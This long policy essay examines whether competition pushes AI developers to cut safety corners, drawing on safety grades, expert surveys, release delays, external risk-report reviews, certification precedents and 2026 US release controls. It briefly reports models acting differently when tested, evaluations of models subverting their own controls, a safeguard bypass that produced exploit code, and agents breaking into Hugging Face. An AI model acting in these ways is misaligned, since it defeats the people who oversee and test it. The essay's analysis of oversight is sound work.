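| OpenAI's shorter tests (2025) | Unclear | Yes | Yes, with GPT-4 | No | Moderate |
| OpenAI's end to persuasion tests (2025) | Unclear | No | No | No | Weak |
| GPT-4.1 without a report (2025) | Unclear | No | No | No | Weak |
| Late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 (2025) | Unclear | No | No | No | Weak |
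| Anthropic's redactions (2026) | Does not apply | Yes, from the company | No | Yes | Strong, for disclosure only |

### Scores and grades

Individual cases can be misleading because journalists are more likely to report on companies that cut corners than on companies that don't. Studies that score every company by the same standard avoid this problem.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on eight promises that companies had made to President Biden's White House. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

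OpenAI earned the top score in the same year that its testers complained of having only days to test. This was possible because the study measured what companies disclosed, not how thoroughly they tested. Similarly, a company that scored zero for protecting model weights may have had security measures that it didn't disclose, perhaps to avoid helping thieves.

The scores show that companies often fail to demonstrate that they have kept voluntary promises, but competition may not be the reason. The promises carried no penalties, so a company with no rivals might also have neglected them.

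The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The institute is not neutral about the race. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." But the grades come from a panel of outside experts, who judge companies on dozens of indicators, including their risk assessments, their safety frameworks and how much they share. In the edition of December 2025, the grades were:

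| Company | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D− |

No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people.

The three companies at the front of the race got the three best grades. This fits the prediction in *Racing to the Precipice* that weaker teams take more risks when each team knows how capable it is, but there are other possible explanations. Small companies may lack the staff for safety research, though that wouldn't explain the grades of Meta and Alibaba. Anthropic's founders also cared about safety before they started the company.

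Changes over time are more informative, because a company's founders and culture stay roughly the same between editions. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. If competition steadily lowered standards, grades should have fallen as it intensified. But five months is a short time, and a company can raise its grade by publishing a better document while giving its testers less time.

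The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of existing research, treats competition as a reason to expect companies to put speed ahead of caution, but it does not measure how much they do so. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave better when tested. This problem would exist even without competition, and it means a company could double its testing time and still miss a danger. Testing time is therefore only a rough guide to a model's safety.

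### What experts, employees and companies say

Experts think competition is among the most serious risks from AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

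The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest of any risk. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic precautions, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10% even with precautions, so the experts seem to think competition is one of the more manageable risks.

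The survey records expert opinion, so it can't settle whether competition leads companies to cut corners. It defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of companies releasing unsafe systems, so the experts estimated how bad the effect would be, not whether it exists. The panel may also have attracted people who already worry about races. Many of the paper's authors took part as experts, and one author, The Anh Han, helped build the race models described earlier.

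Employees of AI companies are closer to the decisions, and 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that international competition would make the margin for error increasingly small.

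So many people would be unlikely to invent a pressure on their own employers. But the statement describes the pressure in general and doesn't identify a test that a company shortened or a release that it rushed. The eight people who spoke to the Financial Times are better witnesses to what competition has already changed.

By contrast, Saeri and colleagues found that almost no large companies acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900, checking 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, to see which of the 24 risks each company acknowledged. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

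The companies' silence is weak evidence either way. The sample omits several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers compiled it. A listed company also has little to gain from telling its shareholders that it may race at the expense of safety.

### The race to the top

Amodei concedes that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real." But he thinks competition for employees, customers and good publicity can also spread responsible practices, which he calls a race to the top. He doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

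His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this works best for the leading company but also, to some extent, for one that is behind.

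Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can lead this "race to the top" only by also racing to build superintelligence, which makes its rivals speed up as well as copy its practices. That trade is bad if, as he thinks, the practices at the top are still inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit, which could mislead its rivals about what employees want.

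If Amodei is right, practices should spread between companies without a law and stay demanding as they spread. The best recent test is the use of embedded evaluators. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a response to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16, 32 days later.

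The timing here is much stronger evidence of competitive pressure than in the cases of late reports, because OpenAI responded within hours to a specific step by a rival. Other causes also contributed. Both companies signed the White House accord, which called for outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI had its own reason to reassure the public after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But Altman made his pledge 17 days before the accord, so the accord better explains why OpenAI carried out the programme than why it made the pledge.

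OpenAI carried out a narrower version than Altman had promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors have no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

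The assessments are also short and limited to particular subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, its members must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

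OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should make a limited assessment harder to mistake for a complete one.

Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but thinks the programme plainly falls short of employee-level access. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

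This is moderate evidence for a race to the top. A rival's example moved OpenAI to do something it had not done before, but OpenAI has not yet matched the most demanding part. A public pledge earns most of its goodwill on the day a company makes it, while the access takes staff time and exposes secrets for as long as it lasts. Competition for reputation should therefore produce pledges more readily than access, unless outsiders compare the details as NPR and Mowshowitz did.

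### Holding models back

The simplest prediction about a race is that companies release models as soon as they can. In April 2026 Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was unusually good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. In Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei counts later pauses in model launches among the company's voluntary safety practices. (The withdrawals that the Commerce Department ordered in June are a separate matter, since Anthropic had no choice.)

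Keeping a model from most customers costs revenue, so these decisions are evidence that companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. But a company with a long lead loses fewer customers by holding back, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Stronger evidence would be a company restricting a model when a rival was already selling one as good.

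On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay runs from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

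Amodei said no security incident had forced Anthropic to delay the release of its next model, and the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Reassigning that many people is harder to fake than changing a release schedule that outsiders haven't seen.

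In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Only about a twentieth of the delay carries through because Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the six weeks.

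The same model gives a much larger effect for the 14-day wait that Anthropic will try before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What is delayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, for every model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait, for every model | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
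| 14-day wait, for every model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait, for every model | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The two figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not an independent check on Lifland's. The waiting period has more effect than the single delay because each generation of AI becomes available later to help build the next.

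Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible and therefore judges the delay by how much time it gains. Anthropic gave a somewhat different purpose for it. If the six weeks make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. The small figure is more relevant to competition. Anthropic put off its next product by at least six weeks but may have lost only a few days of research progress, so it gave up less in the race than it would have by stopping completely for six weeks.

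Anthropic may also have had other reasons for the delay. Its shares had begun trading on November 19, and that day more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against AI that improves itself. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% after Amodei announced the delay. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to do the company much harm, and some may have thought it would help. A single day's share price is weak evidence, but if a company gains from looking careful, it is in the kind of race Amodei describes.

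One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third noted that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by a similar amount that autumn, and thought that Chinese companies were falling behind. If so, Anthropic delayed when it would lose less ground than usual, and we can infer less from the decision about what it would do if a rival were speeding up.

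Anthropic could still have been worried about safety if any of these explanations is true, and the staff moves make it unlikely that the delay was only for appearances. The delay is moderate evidence that a leading company will accept some competitive disadvantage to be cautious. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic extended the delay after a rival released a better model.

### Visible commitments and actual safety

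Most of this evidence is about things outsiders can see, such as reports, pledges and release dates, which may be quite different from what they can't see. Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

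METR saw the internal version of the report, and some examples missing from the public version made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A study that scored companies on public documents would have credited Anthropic for publishing the report and letting outsiders review it, but could not have accounted for the weaker monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on the internal report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

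A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Competition may have influenced how Anthropic read the threshold, but an honest company with no rivals might have read it the same way.

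Neither review attributes the weaknesses it found to competition. Even a company under no time pressure might struggle to rule out misalignment with current methods. The reviews are better evidence of how far to trust a good score or a strict-looking policy than of the effects of competition. If the risk was low in July mainly because capability was limited, that reason weakens with each more capable model, however much Anthropic publishes about the model. Anthropic is using its training delay to improve alignment and security before the next such model, but outsiders cannot tell from the length of the delay alone whether it worked.

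## Voluntary certification and professional standards under competition

Voluntary certification can reward AI developers for taking care that no law requires. If customers will pay more for a model that a trusted third party has checked, the extra revenue can make up for the time and money a developer spends on safety, even if its rivals spend none. Whether this works depends mainly on who is harmed when a model is unsafe, and on who chooses and pays the certifier.

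### When a trusted mark pays for itself

In the second-hand car market described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the seller knows whether a car is a bad one (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, so people with good cars tend to keep them. Leland's case for minimum standards builds on this, but Akerlof also lists remedies that need no law. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying that brand.

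A certificate could have rescued the market in the earlier example, where a product of quality q costs q dollars to supply and is worth 1.5q dollars to a buyer. Suppose a certifier can measure quality accurately and charges $10. A seller of quality 90 can then charge up to $135, which leaves a $35 profit after the certifier's fee and the $90 supply cost. Certification is profitable for every seller with a quality above 20. It therefore excludes only the worst fifth of products, compared with the third removed by the legal minimum of 33⅓, and no legislature has to choose the standard. Metzger revisited Leland's model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and found that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society. The lemons problem alone therefore does not justify licensing.

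*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI and distinguishes two kinds of quality that buyers struggle to see. Outsiders can detect "credence attributes", such as bias, only by observing a system many times. They can't detect "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system before releasing it, without inside information.

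In a race between AI developers, a company that cuts its testing from six months to a week loses no sales if customers don't know about the cut. A certifier with access to the company's records could tell them. It could also tell rivals whether the company is still testing thoroughly, which might be enough to keep them all doing so if they are in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to be careful as long as the others are.

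### When the harm falls on someone else

Customers pay a premium for certification only if they want what the certificate attests. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and saves the developer's customers $30 million, for example by stopping a coding agent from deleting their files. Customers would pay up to $30 million more for a model certified to have the safeguard, so the developer gains by adding it.

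Now suppose another safeguard, also costing $20 million, makes it harder for a stranger to build a biological weapon. It prevents an expected $500 million of harm a year, but only $1 million of that harm would fall on the developer's customers. If they care only about their own losses, they will pay at most $1 million extra, so the developer loses at least $19 million by adding a safeguard that is worth far more than it costs. Better information doesn't help here, because customers would pay no more even if the certificate were perfectly accurate and they all believed it.

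Customers may even prefer the more dangerous model, since strict filters also block some harmless requests.

Some customers care about other people or about their own reputations. Cihon and colleagues note that voluntary certification can succeed where corporate customers value ethical conduct, and that governments can strengthen it with tax credits or liability for harm. Liability would still be weak against the worst disasters. A government could also buy only certified models. According to the research Cihon and colleagues review, mandatory programmes have higher compliance rates, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective.

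### The licence that few software engineers wanted

Professional standards work on individuals instead of companies. The closest precedent for AI is the attempt to license software engineers in the United States.

Texas has restricted the professional title "engineer" to people with a state licence since 1937, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*. In June 1998 the state's engineering board recognised software engineering as a distinct discipline, and Texas became the first state to license it. No suitable exam existed yet, so applicants needed nine references, five of them from licensed engineers, and at least 16 years of experience, or 12 with an accredited engineering degree (Speed, 1999, *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?*).

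The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, at first agreed to help write an exam. *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers*, an article written while the ACM was still involved, predicted that licensing would "likely spread to most of the U.S." But in May 1999 the ACM's council voted to oppose licensing, and the society withdrew from the work in Texas. In June 2000 it also left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

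By May 2002 Texas had 44 licensed software engineers. The state stopped licensing them on experience alone in 2006, and a national exam in software engineering was introduced in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that only 15 people took the exam for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. In February 2018 NCEES decided to drop the exam after a final sitting in April 2019.

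Some of the objections to licensing were about competition and hiring:

- Opponents in Texas said that companies would leave the state or avoid moving there. A 1999 bill to halt the licensing, at least temporarily, died in committee. Three years later *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, by a member of the board's advisory committee, reported no evidence that any company had left.
- Nancy Leveson and John Knight chaired an ACM task force on software that can endanger lives. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, the chairs argued that nobody would accept a licence that shut many people out of a field with a "large and unsatisfied demand for practitioners".
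- They also warned that licensed engineers would become open to malpractice suits. Insurance against these cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions.

Other objections did not depend on competition between companies or a shortage of programmers. *Not Now, Not Like This*, which explains the ACM council's decision, argues that no test could ensure that those who passed would write safe programs, because software had nothing like a building code. The task force found no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software. All candidates also had to pass a general engineering exam that covered thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, which was too slow for computing.

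The ACM's official reasons were mainly about knowledge, but the shortage of programmers made that problem worse. The task force expected examiners to set the pass mark at "minimal competence", and a licence that nearly everyone could get would have done little for safety.

I think so few people took the exam mainly because most software engineers didn't need a licence, rather than because of either kind of objection. As Speed explains, Texas exempted engineers who worked only on their full-time employer's own facilities and products, provided they didn't call themselves engineers outside the company. The licensing requirement therefore applied mostly to consultants and missed nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two professors who had opposed licensing reported in 2002 that it had had practically no effect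 and that no student had asked them about it. An NCEES official told NSPE that "it's tough to get people to take the exam" when state boards don't regulate the field.

The Texas record is also weak evidence about competition, because companies had little reason to leave a state over a rule that exempted their employees.

Britain tried a purely voluntary version. In a sidebar to Speed's article, Trevor Burridge, a freelance consultant, says that software engineers there had been able to become chartered engineers for almost a decade, but few had bothered. Employers saw no point in asking for a qualification that hardly anyone had, so engineers saw no point in getting it.

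### Licensing the people who build AI

The plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis published in 2026 would regulate companies and models, but not license the people who build the models. Anthropic's June framework comes closest, mentioning licences for outside evaluators.

A licence for AI practitioners would face many of the same problems. Frontier developers employ most of the people it would need to cover, so an exemption like the one in Texas would defeat the purpose. Companies compete hard for a small number of researchers and would probably object to any exam that kept some of them out. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties in a model, so it isn't clear what the exam would test.

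A licensing law could avoid the hiring problem by following civil engineering, where hundreds of people may work on a design but only the person who authorises it for submission to the state needs a licence. The law could require one licensed person at each frontier developer to sign off every release. Finding a few such people per company would hardly affect recruitment. A manager who wanted to release early would have to persuade someone who could lose the right to practise as well as their job. The licensing exam would still need agreed content.

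### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can already get a certificate for how they manage AI under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to have a policy on AI, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that the company does this in the part of its business that the certificate covers.

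Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft have obtained certificates for some of their AI services.

The certificate does not show that a model has passed any particular safety test. The standard also sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, because the company decides which risks are acceptable.

Some evidence suggests that certificates of this type can reflect how companies behave. ISO 14001 is roughly the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. Studies reviewed by Cihon and colleagues found that companies with an ISO 14001 certificate were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices polluted less or otherwise performed better. This may be partly because cleaner companies are more likely to apply.

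Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification fails. A company may get the certificate without doing what the certificate attests, or it may meet every requirement without achieving the certificate's purpose. The second seems the greater danger with ISO/IEC 42001. A frontier developer could assess the risk of misalignment every year, record that nobody knows how to measure it well, and release the model anyway. METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic's risk report was far from ruling out misalignment, which a customer relying on Anthropic's ISO certificate would not have learned.

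A certificate for a management system also doesn't delay releases, since a new model doesn't need a new certificate. Competing companies can therefore get certified with little disadvantage, but certification is weak evidence that they aren't rushing.

Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence, with serious consequences for failing. They also warn that good companies will stay away if the assessment is too onerous. When companies are racing to release models, delay is probably the most onerous part, so a voluntary scheme that tested each model thoroughly before release might attract few of the companies it was meant for.

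### Emissions tests in New York

Certifiers also compete for customers. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and the state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars, even though other people breathe the exhaust. A returning driver is valuable because servicing and repairs on a single car can cost over $2,000 a year.

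*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests that 11,423 garages and other facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for its make and model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, each extra rival removed more than 1% of the failures. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect.

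Garages close together might differ from isolated ones in other ways. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked whether the effect was larger where leniency was easier or more profitable:

| Group | Change in pass rate with one more rival nearby (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| All garages | +0.09 |
| Garages that test only their own fleet | No increase |
| Cars from before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate | +0.25 |
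| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less | No significant change |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |

Bennett and colleagues say they can't prove that competition caused the leniency, since garages choose where to open. But it is hard to think of another cause that would affect old cars and not new ones, or public garages and not private fleets. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if garages had faced no nearby rivals.

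All of these garages held state licences that they could lose. In 2010 officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Charlie Bullock worried that under Anthropic's draft bill, unlicensed evaluators would compete to be lenient. New York's experience suggests that he was right to worry, but that licensing evaluators would not be enough to prevent this.

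Competition does less damage when a false pass hurts the customer. A bank that buys an AI system to handle its accounts has good reason to avoid certifiers who pass everyone, so a certifier can win business by being strict. In New York, the driver and the garage both gained from a false pass. A developer and its auditor are in much the same position when the AI system endangers the public rather than the customer.

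### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. Under the existing safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet auditors often charged less for an audit than the required measurements cost, so they were presumably skipping some of them.

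Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and they randomly placed 233 of these under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Other plants paid an average of about 24,000.
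- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Among the other plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system reduced the rate of false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut it most.

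Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Random assignment would probably have helped much less if auditors' fees had still been too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements.

The fall in pollution also depended on the law. Honest reports gave the plants a reason to clean up because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity.

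### Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays

Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be the same one that failed in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their environmental auditors, who routinely underreported pollution.

An AI auditor may be under more pressure to please its clients than a garage that tests cars. The average facility in Bennett and colleagues' study tested about 600 cars a year, so one driver accounted for less than 0.2% of its tests. An auditor with four frontier developers as equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one of them left. A nonprofit evaluator that charges no fee avoids this problem, but it still depends on the developer for access to models and staff.

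However, few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a developer has less chance to shop around for a lenient one than a driver in New York does for a lenient garage. This could change once audits become a bigger business. In New York, new garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to competition with the most leniency.

Two parts of the Gujarat system would be fairly easy to copy. A standards body could assign auditors, and developers could pay into a common fund. Anthropic suggested both in June, though its October draft bill let a lab pay its evaluator directly.

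Competition between developers makes it harder to assign auditors to them at random, because a company might have to show its research to an auditor that had just worked for a rival. Strict confidentiality rules would help, and so would a waiting period before an auditor could move between competitors. But there are so few auditors that a long waiting period could leave none to assign.

Checking the auditors' work would be harder still. An engineer in Gujarat could take a second sample from the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned. A second team could at least repeat some of the first team's tests. Duflo and colleagues mention another possibility from economic theory, changing something at random to see whether the auditor reports it. For AI, this could mean giving auditors a version of a model with a dangerous behaviour deliberately trained into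 it, and paying them more if they find it.

Developers could agree to all of this without a law, but a developer assigned a strict auditor could then leave the scheme. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

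## When a mandatory rule removes the penalty for caution

A developer can leave a voluntary scheme as soon as it becomes inconvenient, but it can't leave a law. Even so, a law doesn't automatically make caution affordable. In the example of the two labs, the licence worked because it bound both labs from the same day, and because each could foresee the penalty and neither could talk its way out of it. A real rule has to meet similar conditions:

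- Coverage: it binds every competitor that could take customers or the technical lead from a careful company.
- Timing: it starts to bind them all at the same time.
- Predictability: developers know the standard in advance, and the authority decides by a deadline.
- Independence: companies don't simply stop racing each other to release and start competing for quick or lenient decisions from the regulator.

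A rule that fails any of these conditions can bring back the penalty for caution. If it applies to lab A in January but not to lab B until July, A has to be careful for six months while B can still rush.

Unpredictable reviews can do harm even when every lab must go through them. Suppose lab A submits a model 20 days before lab B. If every review takes 30 days, A still releases 20 days ahead. If each review is equally likely to take 10 days or 50, the average is still 30 days, but B has a one-in-four chance of releasing first. Both labs then have a good reason to lobby for the short review.

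### The US release controls of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after weeks of conflict inside the White House, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Before any review existed, some industry officials had pushed to cut the 90-day review in his abandoned May draft to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

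The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following system:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
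3. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, so the public might have to wait longer. The same section of the order also says that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

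According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump could not have created such a requirement by himself, because the order cites no statute that would support one. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable. It says the order rejected a Food and Drug Administration for AI but began to build something a compulsory system would need, a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Amodei wanted the government to do more, but wrote that he was grateful for the order as a step in that direction.

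On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Officials had tried to persuade the company to wait, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

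The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order took a product off the market for a capability that customers could still get from its competitors.

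On June 26 the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had re-evaluated the risk of the models being diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

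The government treated OpenAI differently. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 before the launch, the first request of its kind according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had already been showing officials the model for about a month. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It released the model broadly on July 9 (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

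| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | A binding order | A request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Time until the public could use it | 19 days | 13 days |

### Control one company at a time

The controls were badly timed. For two weeks, only Anthropic had to keep its best models off the market, while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5. At the end of June, the White House was still trying to get Meta to submit its models for the voluntary review that OpenAI and Google had joined (Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

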